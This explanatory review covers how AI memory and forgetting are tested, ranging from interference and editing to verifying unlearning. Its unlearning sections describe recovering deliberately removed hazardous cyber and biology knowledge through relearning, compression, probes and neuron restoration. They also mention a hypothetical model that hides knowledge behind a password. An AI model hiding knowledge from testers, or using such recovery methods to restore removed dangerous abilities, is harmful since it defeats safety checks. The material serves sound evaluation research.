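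Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Many models' accuracy fell to almost zero, whereas people's accuracy on similar tasks levels off. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly the values just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and with the most updates, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Competition explains the old values well, but the values that never appeared suggest a more general breakdown.

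Competition can also produce the straight line. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyse a simplified transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. In the simplest case, the latest value gets r times as much attention as each of k old values, so the model answers correctly with probability r/(r + k). Adding old values lowers accuracy even though r stays the same. If r is 20, accuracy is 83% with 4 old values, 56% with 16, 24% with 64 and 7% with 256. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of k is an S-shaped curve with an almost straight middle.

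However, the shape of a curve is weak evidence by itself. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed.

More updates also make the text longer, so decay could explain the decline. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the stream at 46 categories, with 125 or 350 updates each, and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Length alone cannot explain this drop, but the number of old values per category did not change either, and the model had to track and report more answers.

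Guo and colleagues used a closer control that kept the length about the same but replaced the old values with neutral text or assigned them to a different record. GPT-4o answered all of these controls correctly, but when the item had 256 old values of its own, it gave one of them in 32 of 36 cases. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 errors were old values of the right item.

They also checked whether the latest value was still available inside the model. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a linear probe on its last layer still gave the latest one an average probability of 85%. With shuffled labels, probes gave only 3–6%. Old values also received a larger share of attention in failed runs. The researchers then raised the attention scores of the latest value and lowered those of the old ones, which corrected 678 of 711 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-3B and 407 of 455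 in Gemma-2-9B. This method is limited as a repair because a separate program first had to find the latest value. It is more useful as a test, since it shows that the models could still use the value they had failed to choose.

Telling a model to forget the old values hardly helps. When Wang and Sun inserted instructions to forget all previous updates to a category, accuracy with 100 updates improved by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors shifted to cluster around the values just before the instruction. A fake exchange, in which the assistant appeared to have already answered a question about the earlier updates, worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45.

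*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to standard attention, which it says includes every saved token in every computation and cannot selectively block outdated ones. This seems too strong, because attention can give an outdated token almost no weight. The fake exchange may have worked by reducing that weight.

### Results on newer models

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and newer models handle simple updates much better. In the test with 256 old values, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34 right. GPT-4o got at most four right. Longer reasoning may account for much of the improvement, because the newer models could reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o could write at most a sentence of reasoning.

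*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) still found severe interference in 39 models, including GPT-5 and several Claude 4.5 models. With 300 values per category, average accuracy on the latest value was 3%. The lists had 46 categories, as in Wang and Sun's experiment, whereas Guo and colleagues asked for one value at a time. That difference probably explains part of the disagreement, since Llama 4 Maverick did much worse when it had to report more categories.

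Guo and colleagues also tested models on updates that depend on one another. In a log of 2,048 operations, parcels or software files move between 16 slots, and the model must work out what a particular slot contains at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18 and ran out of space to answer in another nine. Both models were right every time when given the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

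Guo and colleagues treat these failures as a more complex form of the same error, and note that Opus's wrong answers were parcels that had been in the slot earlier. But after so many moves, nearly every parcel has probably been in nearly every slot, so almost any wrong answer would be an earlier occupant. In one published case, Opus traced the contents correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next one, which looks more like a slip in a long calculation than competition from an old value. Competing material still seems to play some part, because Sol failed on all four pilot logs but solved them when the experimenters cancelled the irrelevant operations and left the necessary ones in place.

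### The direction of interference

Later material can also disrupt memory for earlier material, which psychologists call retroactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj compared this with interference from earlier material by giving models the same list and asking for either the first value or the latest. All 39 models did better with the first value. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older associations.

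The errors also differed. When the models failed to give the first value, they most often gave no value (51% of errors), whereas when they failed to give the latest, they most often gave another value from the same category (56%). Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two directions probably involve different mechanisms, though they acknowledge that one mechanism with two bottlenecks could produce the same results. The first values may also have been easier to find, because the list appears to open with one value for each of the 46 categories, while the latest values are scattered.

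*M³Eval* (2026), a test of memory for videos, shows a model two similar videos in both orders and asks the same questions about one of them. That video is further from the questions in one order than in the other. Replacing the other video with an unrelated one of the same length would show how much of the difference in results between the two orders comes from distance.

### A theory of forgetting in learning

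To test overwriting, the tester clears the context and trains the model further between questions. Accuracy on old questions is an imperfect measure, because new material sometimes helps with an old task. When it does, a drop in average accuracy is the net result of losses and gains.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, propose a definition that avoids this problem. They consider a learner trained on data drawn from its own predictions. This data contains no new information, so the learner's predictions should stay the same on average. If they change, the update has lost something the learner already had.

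Suppose a learner has counted three heads and one tail, and predicts heads next with probability 3/4. If it trains on a head sampled from its own predictions, that probability rises to 4/5, and if it trains on a sampled tail, it falls to 3/5. It samples heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4, so its average prediction after training is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5, which is still 3/4. A second learner stores only the last flip and predicts that the next one will match it with probability 0.9. If the last flip was a head, training on a flip sampled from its own predictions lowers its average prediction of heads from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, which shows that this learner forgets.

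The formal measure is the propensity to forget:

Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ qₖ*)

Here q is the learner's distribution over future data before the imagined training at time t, qₖ* is its average distribution after k steps of that training, and D measures how much the two differ. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating, which the first learner uses, always scores zero. The neural networks in their experiments forgot even when the training data kept coming from the same source, and the score jumped when the task changed. Training was most efficient at intermediate levels of forgetting.

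Under this definition, a learner can change its weights without forgetting. The definition is less useful for testing whether a model still knows a particular fact, because it measures how forgetful an update is overall. By design, it also excludes stored information that never affects behaviour.

### Following facts through repeated edits

*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how well a model retains individual facts added by knowledge editing. Each edit changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as the age of a fictional person. The researchers made up to 500 edits in a row and, after every ten, tested all the edits so far. A fact's age, Δ, is the number of edits made since that fact was edited. The forgetting curve, F(Δ), gives the average accuracy at each age, and the half-life is the age at which accuracy first falls to half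 its starting value.

The most durable edits to isolated facts came from AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy on earlier edits | Half-life, in edits | Change in accuracy when the question is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 27.5% | 39 | −5.3 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73.3% | 236 | −16.1 points |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 88.5% | 452 | −55.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97.9% | Over 500 | −93.0 points |

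The third column suggests that DeepSeek-R1 forgets almost nothing. But if the drop in the last column applies to the same average, its accuracy on reworded questions is only about 5%, compared with 57% for Llama-3.1. A tester who used only the original wording would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. The edits to DeepSeek-R1 seem to have tied answers to particular wordings without changing much of what the model can say about the people.

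A steep curve can also mislead, because hundreds of edits may damage a model's general abilities. Only 31% of Llama-3 8B's output consisted of valid words after editing with AlphaEdit, and almost none did after editing with MEMIT, an older method. As with ablations, the tester needs control questions, here about facts that nobody edited.

On multiple-choice questions about relationships, some curves rose with age. This could happen without old memories growing stronger, because each curve compares different facts at different ages. Only the first ten edits can reach an age of 490, and the model may have learned these better because few earlier edits had altered it. Gu and colleagues also report how often a correct answer is still correct at the next test, a measure that follows the same facts over time.

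Another way to test for overwriting is to change where the system stores facts. In *MMKE-Bench* (2025), a model that handles images and text gradually lost earlier edits to its weights as later ones accumulated, while a method that kept the edits in a separate memory preserved them. If forgetting depended only on the number of facts or the time since each edit, the separate memory should have lost earlier edits too.

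### When a lost skill comes back

Later training can also make knowledge inaccessible without erasing it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, then on questions about them, until it answered almost perfectly. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the original questions fell to about 10%.

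To test whether the facts were gone, they copied the model at different points in this training, retrained each copy on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts should have stayed near zero, because the retraining never mentioned the people in the test. Instead, copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and even the copy from the end of training reached 96%.

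This is strong evidence that the model had kept most of the facts but lost its ability to use them in answers. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. One pass through half of the original questions is a fair amount of training, but it could not have supplied the missing facts. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that this ability is easy to disrupt and restore because it depends largely on the first few tokens of an answer.

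Zheng and colleagues traced much of the disruption to the lowest layers. Freezing those layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried, apart from replaying old data, reached at most 22%. Deliberately deleted knowledge may come back in the same way.

### Calculating a forgetting score

An agent that keeps notes can forget without any change to its weights, because each update to the notes may displace or obscure an earlier one. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by retesting the agent on earlier tasks. A running average of success is a poor substitute. In one of the paper's experiments, it fell from 100% to 51% for an agent in a simulated household, which could reflect forgetting, harder later tasks or both.

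Their forgetting score compares the accuracy on each task after t further updates with the best accuracy since the agent first met it:

F(t) = average of (best accuracy from update τ to update τ + t, minus accuracy at update τ + t)

Here τ is the update at which the agent met the task, and the average covers every task that has had t later updates. Suppose a tester asks the cooking assistant about three facts, repeating each question enough times to estimate its accuracy:

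| Fact | At first | One update later | Two updates later | Best minus last | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven temperature | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Nut allergy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Favourite soup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The forgetting score, F(2), is 0.2. The last column gives backward transfer, the average change since the first test. It is zero because the improvement on soup cancels the loss on the oven. Average accuracy is also the same at the end as at the start, although the assistant now gets the oven temperature wrong half the time.

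The score is itself biased upward by random variation, because the best result includes the last one and so the score can never be negative. Suppose a stable memory gives the right answer half the time by chance, and the tester asks each question once at each of three stages. The answer will be wrong in the last stage but right in at least one of the earlier two in 0.5 × 0.75 of cases, giving a forgetting score of 0.375 even though nothing has changed. With more stages, the score approaches 0.5. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally increased with the number of later updates, and some of that increase could come from this bias. Repeating each question, or running the same tests with the memory frozen, would show how much of the increase the bias explains.

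Even an accurate forgetting score does not show which process caused the forgetting. Suppose three assistants learn a user's oven temperature on Monday and recall it 90% of the time. By Friday, each has read a lot of unrelated text, seen ten other oven temperatures and been through four nights of further training. Each now recalls the fact 50% of the time, a forgetting score of 0.4. The tester then repeats the week, removing one of these conditions at a time. The first assistant returns to 90% without the unrelated text, which points to decay. The second does so without the other oven temperatures, which points to interference, and the third without the nightly training, which points to overwriting. If retraining the third assistant on questions about other users' ovens also brings the answer back, the fact was still in its weights.

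## Testing whether deleted knowledge is gone

Retraining can also bring back knowledge that developers deleted on purpose. A company may want its model to forget a private address, a copyrighted book or ways of attacking computer networks, and it needs evidence that the deletion worked. If a tester recovers an answer that nobody could have guessed, the model still has the knowledge, but a failed attempt may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the tester used the wrong method. A claim of deletion becomes more credible as it survives stronger tests, which this table lists from weakest to strongest.

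| Evidence | What the tester does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Asks about the deleted material | Knowledge that a different question would bring out |
| Answer probabilities | Compares the probabilities of the possible answers | Knowledge that the model disrupts or blocks before the output |
| Activations | Trains a probe to find the answer | Knowledge in the weights that the prompt does not activate |
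| Relearning | Teaches back some deleted facts and asks about others | Knowledge that stays hidden after this training |
| Comparison with a reference model | Runs the same tests on a model never trained on the material | Differences that none of the tests measures |

### Wrong answers and answer probabilities

A model that fails one question may answer another about the same fact. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts suggested that it had not.

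The tester should also examine the version of the model that users will receive. Developers often store a model's weights less precisely before release, and *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites 2024 research in which this brought back a substantial part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Rounding can cancel small changes made by unlearning. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the released version rounds it to 0.5, the stored value is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

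Multiple-choice tests have another weakness. The model usually replies with a letter, so it has to identify the right answer and then connect it to the right letter, and unlearning may upset only the second step. A tester can avoid the letters by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. Suppose the right answer takes 12 bits to encode and the wrong ones take 15, 16 and 18. The model then gives the right answer eight times the probability of its nearest rival, even if it picks letters at random. (Answers of different lengths need an adjustment, because longer texts take more bits.)

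Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied this test to 23 public models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Their work, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. On the ordinary version of WMDP-cyber, the models' accuracy fell towards chance while their general performance held up, according to the news site Infobae. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports that some models came close to 25%, the rate for guessing among four options (*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026). But 14 of the 23 models still ranked the text of the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

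That is far above the 25% expected from random guessing, but 25% may be too low a baseline. The right answer sometimes reads more naturally than the others, which would help even a model with no knowledge of the subject. Counting only the questions that the original model got right makes this problem more likely, because questions with telltale wording are easier to get right. Running the same test on a model known to lack the knowledge would show how much the wording raises the score. The study also did not examine whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, as Infobae points out.

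### Two ways of hiding an answer

The stronger evidence came from inside the models, where Shone and Dunlap found two patterns. In one, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity than they did before unlearning, but still respond weakly to other text. Their output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that only a particular kind of input triggers. The methods with the best results on the standard test worked this way. A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already described something similar in RMU, a method that disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text.

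In the other pattern, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. Four methods had this effect, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. They also disturbed how the model processes ordinary text.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons to their earlier state brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The choice of neurons therefore mattered, but most of the random ones had probably changed very little during unlearning. A stricter control would restore random neurons that unlearning had changed as much as the selected group.

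Restoring parts of the original model could also put the knowledge back instead of revealing it. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), makes this less likely because it found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, the researchers had to alter 44 to 273 neurons to remove the fact, according to 凤凰网. A small group of neurons is therefore unlikely to contain the answers to many separate questions.

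The nine models that did not rank the right answer first on most questions may also have kept the knowledge. 凤凰网 reports that in models from two of the unlearning methods, the right answer came first 32–47% of the time, but intervening on the activations raised this to 72–84%.

Removing one fact without damaging others is difficult partly because facts share components. In one Llama model, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes "John" both as the author of the fourth Gospel and as part of the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper. Removing that neuron to delete the fact about the tool could damage the one about the Gospel. They suggest that a method that really removed hazardous knowledge might do badly on current tests, which also check that a model keeps its other abilities.

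Refusal, another way models can withhold answers, does not seem to explain most unlearning. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for an internal refusal signal in models produced by six unlearning methods and isolated a clear signal in only one model.

### What the activations still hold

A model's activations can still carry an answer that doesn't affect its output, because the final step computes probabilities only from the differences between the token scores. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If the activations that carry the answer raise every score equally, they have no effect on the output.

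In symbols, the two bounds from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* are:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

S is the answer, R the activations, Z the next token and C the text so far. The theory concerns one direction in the activations, along which μ is the part that depends on the answer and τ² is the variance of the noise. N is the effective variance of μ, which equals its ordinary variance if μ follows a bell curve. ε measures how unequally the direction affects the token scores. With τ² = 0.25, ε = 0.05 and a μ that follows a bell curve with variance 1, the activations carry at least 1.16 bits about the answer, and the next token carries at most 0.004 bits.

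The proof shows that such a gap is possible, but not that unlearning produces it. The first bound also includes whatever the question itself reveals about the answer, which the second leaves out. If a question begins "In what year", the activations will reflect that the answer is a year, even in a model that has never encountered the event.

The paper's experiments give more evidence about real models. For each layer, the researchers trained a new final step, called a probe, on 80% of the deleted questions and answers, then used it to answer the other 20%. After unlearning with a method called NPO, the model answered 2004 when asked what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. On benchmarks about invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, the probes generally recovered more of the deleted knowledge than appeared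 in the model's outputs.

The ranking of the methods depended on the type of probe. On the biology questions, RMU looked better than two other methods in the multiple-choice test, where accuracy was 31.2% for RMU and 41.6% and 42.5% for the others. It had also looked better in earlier work with linear probes. But probes that generated written answers recovered more knowledge after RMU than after either of the other methods.

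These probes may also pick up clues during their own training. The benchmark on invented authors has 400 questions about 20 people, so a random split will usually put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. A probe could then use an author's birthplace to guess the language of her books. Running the same test on a model never trained on these authors would show how much such clues contribute.

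The researchers also tried to remove the hidden information by training a model against the probes during unlearning. The model's outputs about the invented authors then contained the right answer 13.0% of the time, compared with 26.7% before unlearning and 15.6–22.4% with other methods. The paper's introduction calls this perfect forgetting, but its table contradicts this.

### Teaching back some of the facts

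Even a good probe can miss a fact in the weights if the prompt does not make the model retrieve it. Relearning tests train the model a little further to bring out such facts. The simplest version retrains the model on the deleted material and counts the steps it needs to answer correctly, but this also teaches the model the answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining, as in the experiments on spurious forgetting. In one experiment, they invented people and birth years, trained a model on them and then tried to make it forget them all. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Learning one invented person's birth year doesn't help the model guess another's, so accuracy well above chance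 on the fifth group shows that the model had kept those facts.

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the fact been different. For example, if a model has completely unlearned when the World Health Organization was founded, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether it originally learned 1948 or 1949. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

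They measured how much knowledge came back with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. Besides invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger used the dates of real events, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge. They tested three unlearning methods, adjusted so that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was above 88% in every case. Stronger unlearning with RMU still left much of the knowledge about dates recoverable, even when accuracy on other subjects had dropped to 25%.

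The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model with no knowledge still gets some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options. A model that knows nothing scores 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% scores about 62%. Measured from the guessing level, it has recovered about 37 of the 45 points lost, or 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

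A little training can restore much of what was removed, which *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* attributes to the small changes that most unlearning methods make to the weights. The structure that supports an ability stays in place, and further training can reconnect it to the output more easily than it can build a new one. Researchers have also used relearning to judge newer methods. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) tests the method it proposes by following Deeb and Roger in retraining on facts that differ from the test facts but belong to the same category.

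A model can pass this test and still have the knowledge. In the discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a commenter imagines a model that reveals hazardous information only when given a password. If nobody without the password could extract the information, the test would wrongly indicate that it was gone. A less extreme possibility is that the model hides each fact separately, so that reteaching it one person's birthday does not help recover another's.

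To study the second possibility, Deeb and Roger built a reference model that was certain to contain the facts. They first trained only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays, until the model was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The unlearning had to preserve other invented birthdays, which favored hiding particular people's birthdays over hiding birthdays in general. If a relearning test recovers none of the hidden birthdays from this model, the test is not sensitive enough.

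### When recovery is overstated

Relearning tests can make deleted knowledge appear to have survived by teaching it to the model again. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* includes a relearning experiment on news articles, scored by how closely a model reproduces the original text. The original model scored 56.3. Two unlearning methods reduced this to 22.5 and 13.9, but retraining on a small part of the deleted articles raised the scores to 73.2 and 78.9. Because these scores are higher than the original model's, the retraining must have taught the models some of the text. The experiment scored them on the whole set of articles, including the part used for retraining.

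Taking many samples causes a similar problem. A model with a 1% chance of guessing an answer correctly on each attempt has a 47% chance of getting it right at least once in 64 attempts. On a measure based on 64 answers per question about the invented authors, a model treated with RMU scored 96.7 and the original model scored 84.3. The unlearned model can hardly know more about these authors than the original did, so lucky guesses or mistakes by the automatic judge probably account for part of its score.

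Changing a network's internals can also make deleted knowledge seem restored when it isn't. *Hidden not Deleted* examined 100 small networks in which two features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along the same axis. After training had suppressed the output for B, the experimenters tried two internal changes to restore it. Both gave almost the same error on inputs containing B (0.223 and 0.229), so a tester who used only those inputs would have counted both as recoveries. But on a measure of how well each detected B, where guessing scores 0.5, the first scored 0.815 and the second 0.159, because the second responded more strongly to A than to B.

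The same paper found that training can also weaken the information itself. When the experimenters let the part of the network that forms the hidden list change at the same rate as the rest, a linear probe's score for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the old bias no longer helped. More flexible probes still found traces of B, so it was not completely removed.

For a language model, the equivalent of an input without B is a question about something the model never learned. Suppose a tester invents 200 more people, assigns each a random birth year, and leaves them out of all training. If an intervention raises accuracy on the deleted birthdays from 5% to 60% but leaves accuracy on the new people's at 5%, the recovery is probably genuine. If the automatic judge instead marks 40% of the answers about the new people correct, most of the apparent recovery is an artefact.

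### A model that never learned the material

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the unlearned model with a reference model that had the same training without the deleted material. The reference model provides the right baseline for every other test, since it shows how often a model without the material guesses an answer or ranks it first, and how often a probe learns the answer from its own training examples. It also shows how quickly a model learns the material for the first time. If the reference model needs 1,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy and the unlearned model needs 50, the unlearned model has kept something that helps it relearn the material.

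Matching a reference model's answers does not show that the deleted knowledge is gone. In experiments on language and arithmetic tasks, researchers trained an ordinary model to imitate the outputs of a reference model that lacked a particular ability. The ordinary model then relearned the ability much faster than the reference model did, and also faster than a third model trained on the same imitation task from random weights. The ordinary model had evidently kept much of the ability in its weights, although its outputs no longer showed it.

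The main obstacle to this comparison is the cost of training a large model twice, which few organisations can afford. A developer can reduce the cost by using small models, or by adding invented facts in a late stage of training and keeping a copy of the model from before that stage as the reference for those facts. The weakness of the second method is that facts added late may be easier to remove than knowledge that appears throughout the training text.

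Another option is to filter the material out of the training text, so the model is never trained on it. Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models without text on dangerous uses of biology and found that the models were substantially resistant to tampering. But filtering has to happen before training, so it can't be used for a deletion request that arrives afterwards.

### Deleting a record from an external memory

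An AI system may still give an answer after an engineer has deleted the fact from its database and confirmed that the record is missing. This can happen for at least three reasons. The model may also have the fact in its weights, the search may find the fact another way, such as through a record under the person's maiden name, or it may find a similar record that happens to contain the same answer.

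One audit separated these causes in models designed to keep their factual knowledge in a database. It covered 12,228 deletions across 13 databases and compared three conditions:

| Condition | What a right answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Database intact | The system could answer before the deletion |
| Fact deleted, retrieval on | The fact survives somewhere, or another record supplies the answer |
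| Fact deleted, retrieval off | The model has the fact in its weights or guessed it |

The log of retrieved records then shows which record, if any, supplied the answer. With retrieval off, the models almost never gave the deleted answer, however the auditors worded the prompt. With retrieval on, the models still answered correctly after 0.7% of deletions in the database released with them and 13.6% in the most difficult database, which the auditors built to make deletion fail. Nearly all of these answers came from records similar to the deleted ones.

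If two people with similar names were born in Leeds and the first person's record has been deleted, the system may mistakenly use the second person's record and still give the first person's birthplace correctly. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the company promised, because the record is gone but users can still get the information. The low leakage from the weights may not apply to ordinary assistants, since the designers of the tested models deliberately kept facts out of the weights.

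Agents that summarise their own notes create further copies that are harder to find. Suppose the cooking assistant has saved a note that a user's oven runs 35°C too hot. After a successful recipe, it adds another note: "Focaccia worked well with the dial at 185." The user later asks the company to delete the fact about her oven, and the program removes the first note. A search of the store for "35" or "too hot" now finds nothing. But focaccia normally bakes at 220°C, so the assistant can work out the error from the second note and apply it to other recipes. A record of the deletion request could also reveal the fact if it quotes what the user wanted deleted.

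The tester can look for such traces by comparing this assistant with one whose user never mentioned her oven. Both should now recommend the normal setting for a new recipe. If the fact doesn't lead to one distinctive answer, the tester needs to run the comparison many times. Suppose the assistant suggests cashews in 30 of 100 curries for a user who never mentioned an allergy, but in 10 of 100 for a user whose allergy it has supposedly deleted. The difference is more than 3.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester could then remove the remaining notes one at a time to find which one still contains the fact. A company can make this search much shorter by having its program record the sources of each summary it writes.

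### Erasing a fact by subtraction

Some memories allow a much more precise check. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) adds such a memory to Kathleen, a small model that reads text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and uses no attention. The memory is a single list of 2,048 numbers. To store a character, the program combines it with a key made from the characters before it and adds the result, another list of 2,048 numbers, to the memory.

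Because the memory is a sum, the program can erase a fact by calculating what the fact added and subtracting it. Similarly, subtracting 5 from 3 + 5 + 9 leaves 12, the same total as if the 5 had never been added.

Fountzoulas tested this with five facts hidden in random filler text. Each fact paired a short key with a value that the model had to reproduce.

| Length of text | Recall before erasure | Erased fact | Other four facts | Erased fact, using the memory alone |
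|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% | 2.6% |

Chance is 3.8%, so recall of the erased fact fell to about chance while the other facts stayed intact. Kathleen bases its predictions on both the added memory and a running state that fades. The last column shows recall from the memory alone, which would have stayed high if the fact had survived there and the running state overrode it.

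Checking that recall has fallen to chance tests only the system's answers. A tester could check the memory itself by running the same text with filler in place of the fact, subtracting the filler's contribution too, and comparing the two memories number by number. Any difference beyond rounding error would be a trace of the deleted fact. Traces can remain because the key for each new character includes the preceding characters, so the first few characters stored after the fact have parts of it in their keys. One version of the memory also fades a little with each new entry. If a fact has faded to 80% of its original strength, subtracting the full amount leaves −20% of it behind. Both problems can be fixed exactly because the program can calculate every contribution.

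The running state needs a separate test because subtraction does not alter it. Fountzoulas found that it recalled almost nothing by itself, but a probe might find information that the model's answers don't reveal. The method also requires the original text of the fact, and it cannot remove anything from the weights. So far it has worked in models with fewer than a million parameters. When Fountzoulas attached the memory to a larger model that processes whole words, the memory made little difference to predictions.

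### Knowledge in removable modules

Developers can apply a similar idea to the weights by deciding before training where to store certain knowledge. With a method called GRAM, they keep knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology and cyberattack techniques in separate modules, which they can remove before releasing the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists this work, from July 2026, and an earlier project that confined dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers could remove it after training.

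After modular training, the developers can test the specific claim that the knowledge is in the module and nowhere else. They can remove the module and compare what remains with a model trained without that category of text.

AE Studio (2026), which developed the method with Anthropic, reports that one modular model matched several models trained separately from scratch, at every size tested. Its chief executive says the released model behaved as if it had never learned the removed material, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. Both claims come from AE Studio's own press release, but the tests they describe are the right kinds.

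Anthropic is more cautious. It has not tried GRAM on its largest models or in a production training process, and it measured performance by how well the models predicted text on average, which can hide a few important facts that survived. A stronger evaluation would also include questioning the models about the removed subject and retraining them on part of it to see whether the rest returns.

Modules also work only for categories chosen in advance. Developers could use one to remove virology from a model, but they couldn't remove the address of a customer who asks for its deletion after training unless they had already set aside a module for such data. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor modules can isolate them. For example, a biology student and someone planning an attack both need to know how viruses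 enter cells, so removing a module that contains this knowledge would take it away from both.

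## Testing for analogical reasoning

A tester can check memory with an invented fact, such as an oven that runs 35°C too hot. Analogical reasoning is harder to isolate because it is a process, and a system can answer many familiar analogies without carrying it out. A model that completes "hot is to cold as tall is to" with "short" may have identified hot and cold as opposites and then looked for the opposite of tall. Alternatively, "tall" and "short" may have appeared together so often in its training data that the first pair made no difference.

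A system with the intended mechanism represents the relations within one case (the source), maps them onto a second case (the target), and uses the mapping to infer what is missing from the target. A system could also answer correctly by recalling a familiar pair, such as tall and short, or by matching surface features, such as choosing the story that shares the most words with the source.

### Structure mapping and Copycat

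The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, distinguishes the attributes of single objects from the relations between objects. In the analogy between an atom and the solar system, "the sun is yellow" describes an attribute and "the sun attracts the planets" describes a relation. The reasoner ignores attributes such as colour and size and pairs objects that play the same role, matching the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. If several mappings are possible, according to the theory, the reasoner prefers the one that preserves a connected system of relations, especially causal ones. The reasoner then applies to the atom what was known only about the solar system. Someone who knows that attraction keeps the planets in orbit can infer that attraction also holds the electrons.

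Gentner and colleagues later wrote stories that separate causes from surface features. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reprints one about a mule who suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. Both candidate analogies are about a girl named Cindy who can't afford some records. In the first, she already suspects that the records are bad and wants to check. In the second, she wants the records and decides that they are probably boring only after learning the price. The objects are the same in both, so the order of cause and effect should identify the first story as the better analogy. But Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct story also tends to follow the source sentence by sentence, so a system could choose it by its surface form.

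A looser definition makes this problem worse. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a theoretical study of transformers, defines an analogical argument as one that concludes that two entities probably share a further property because they share certain others, and describes this as consistent with Gentner's theory. However, a system could meet the definition by counting shared features, without representing any relation between objects, so success on a task based on this definition is weak evidence of structure mapping.

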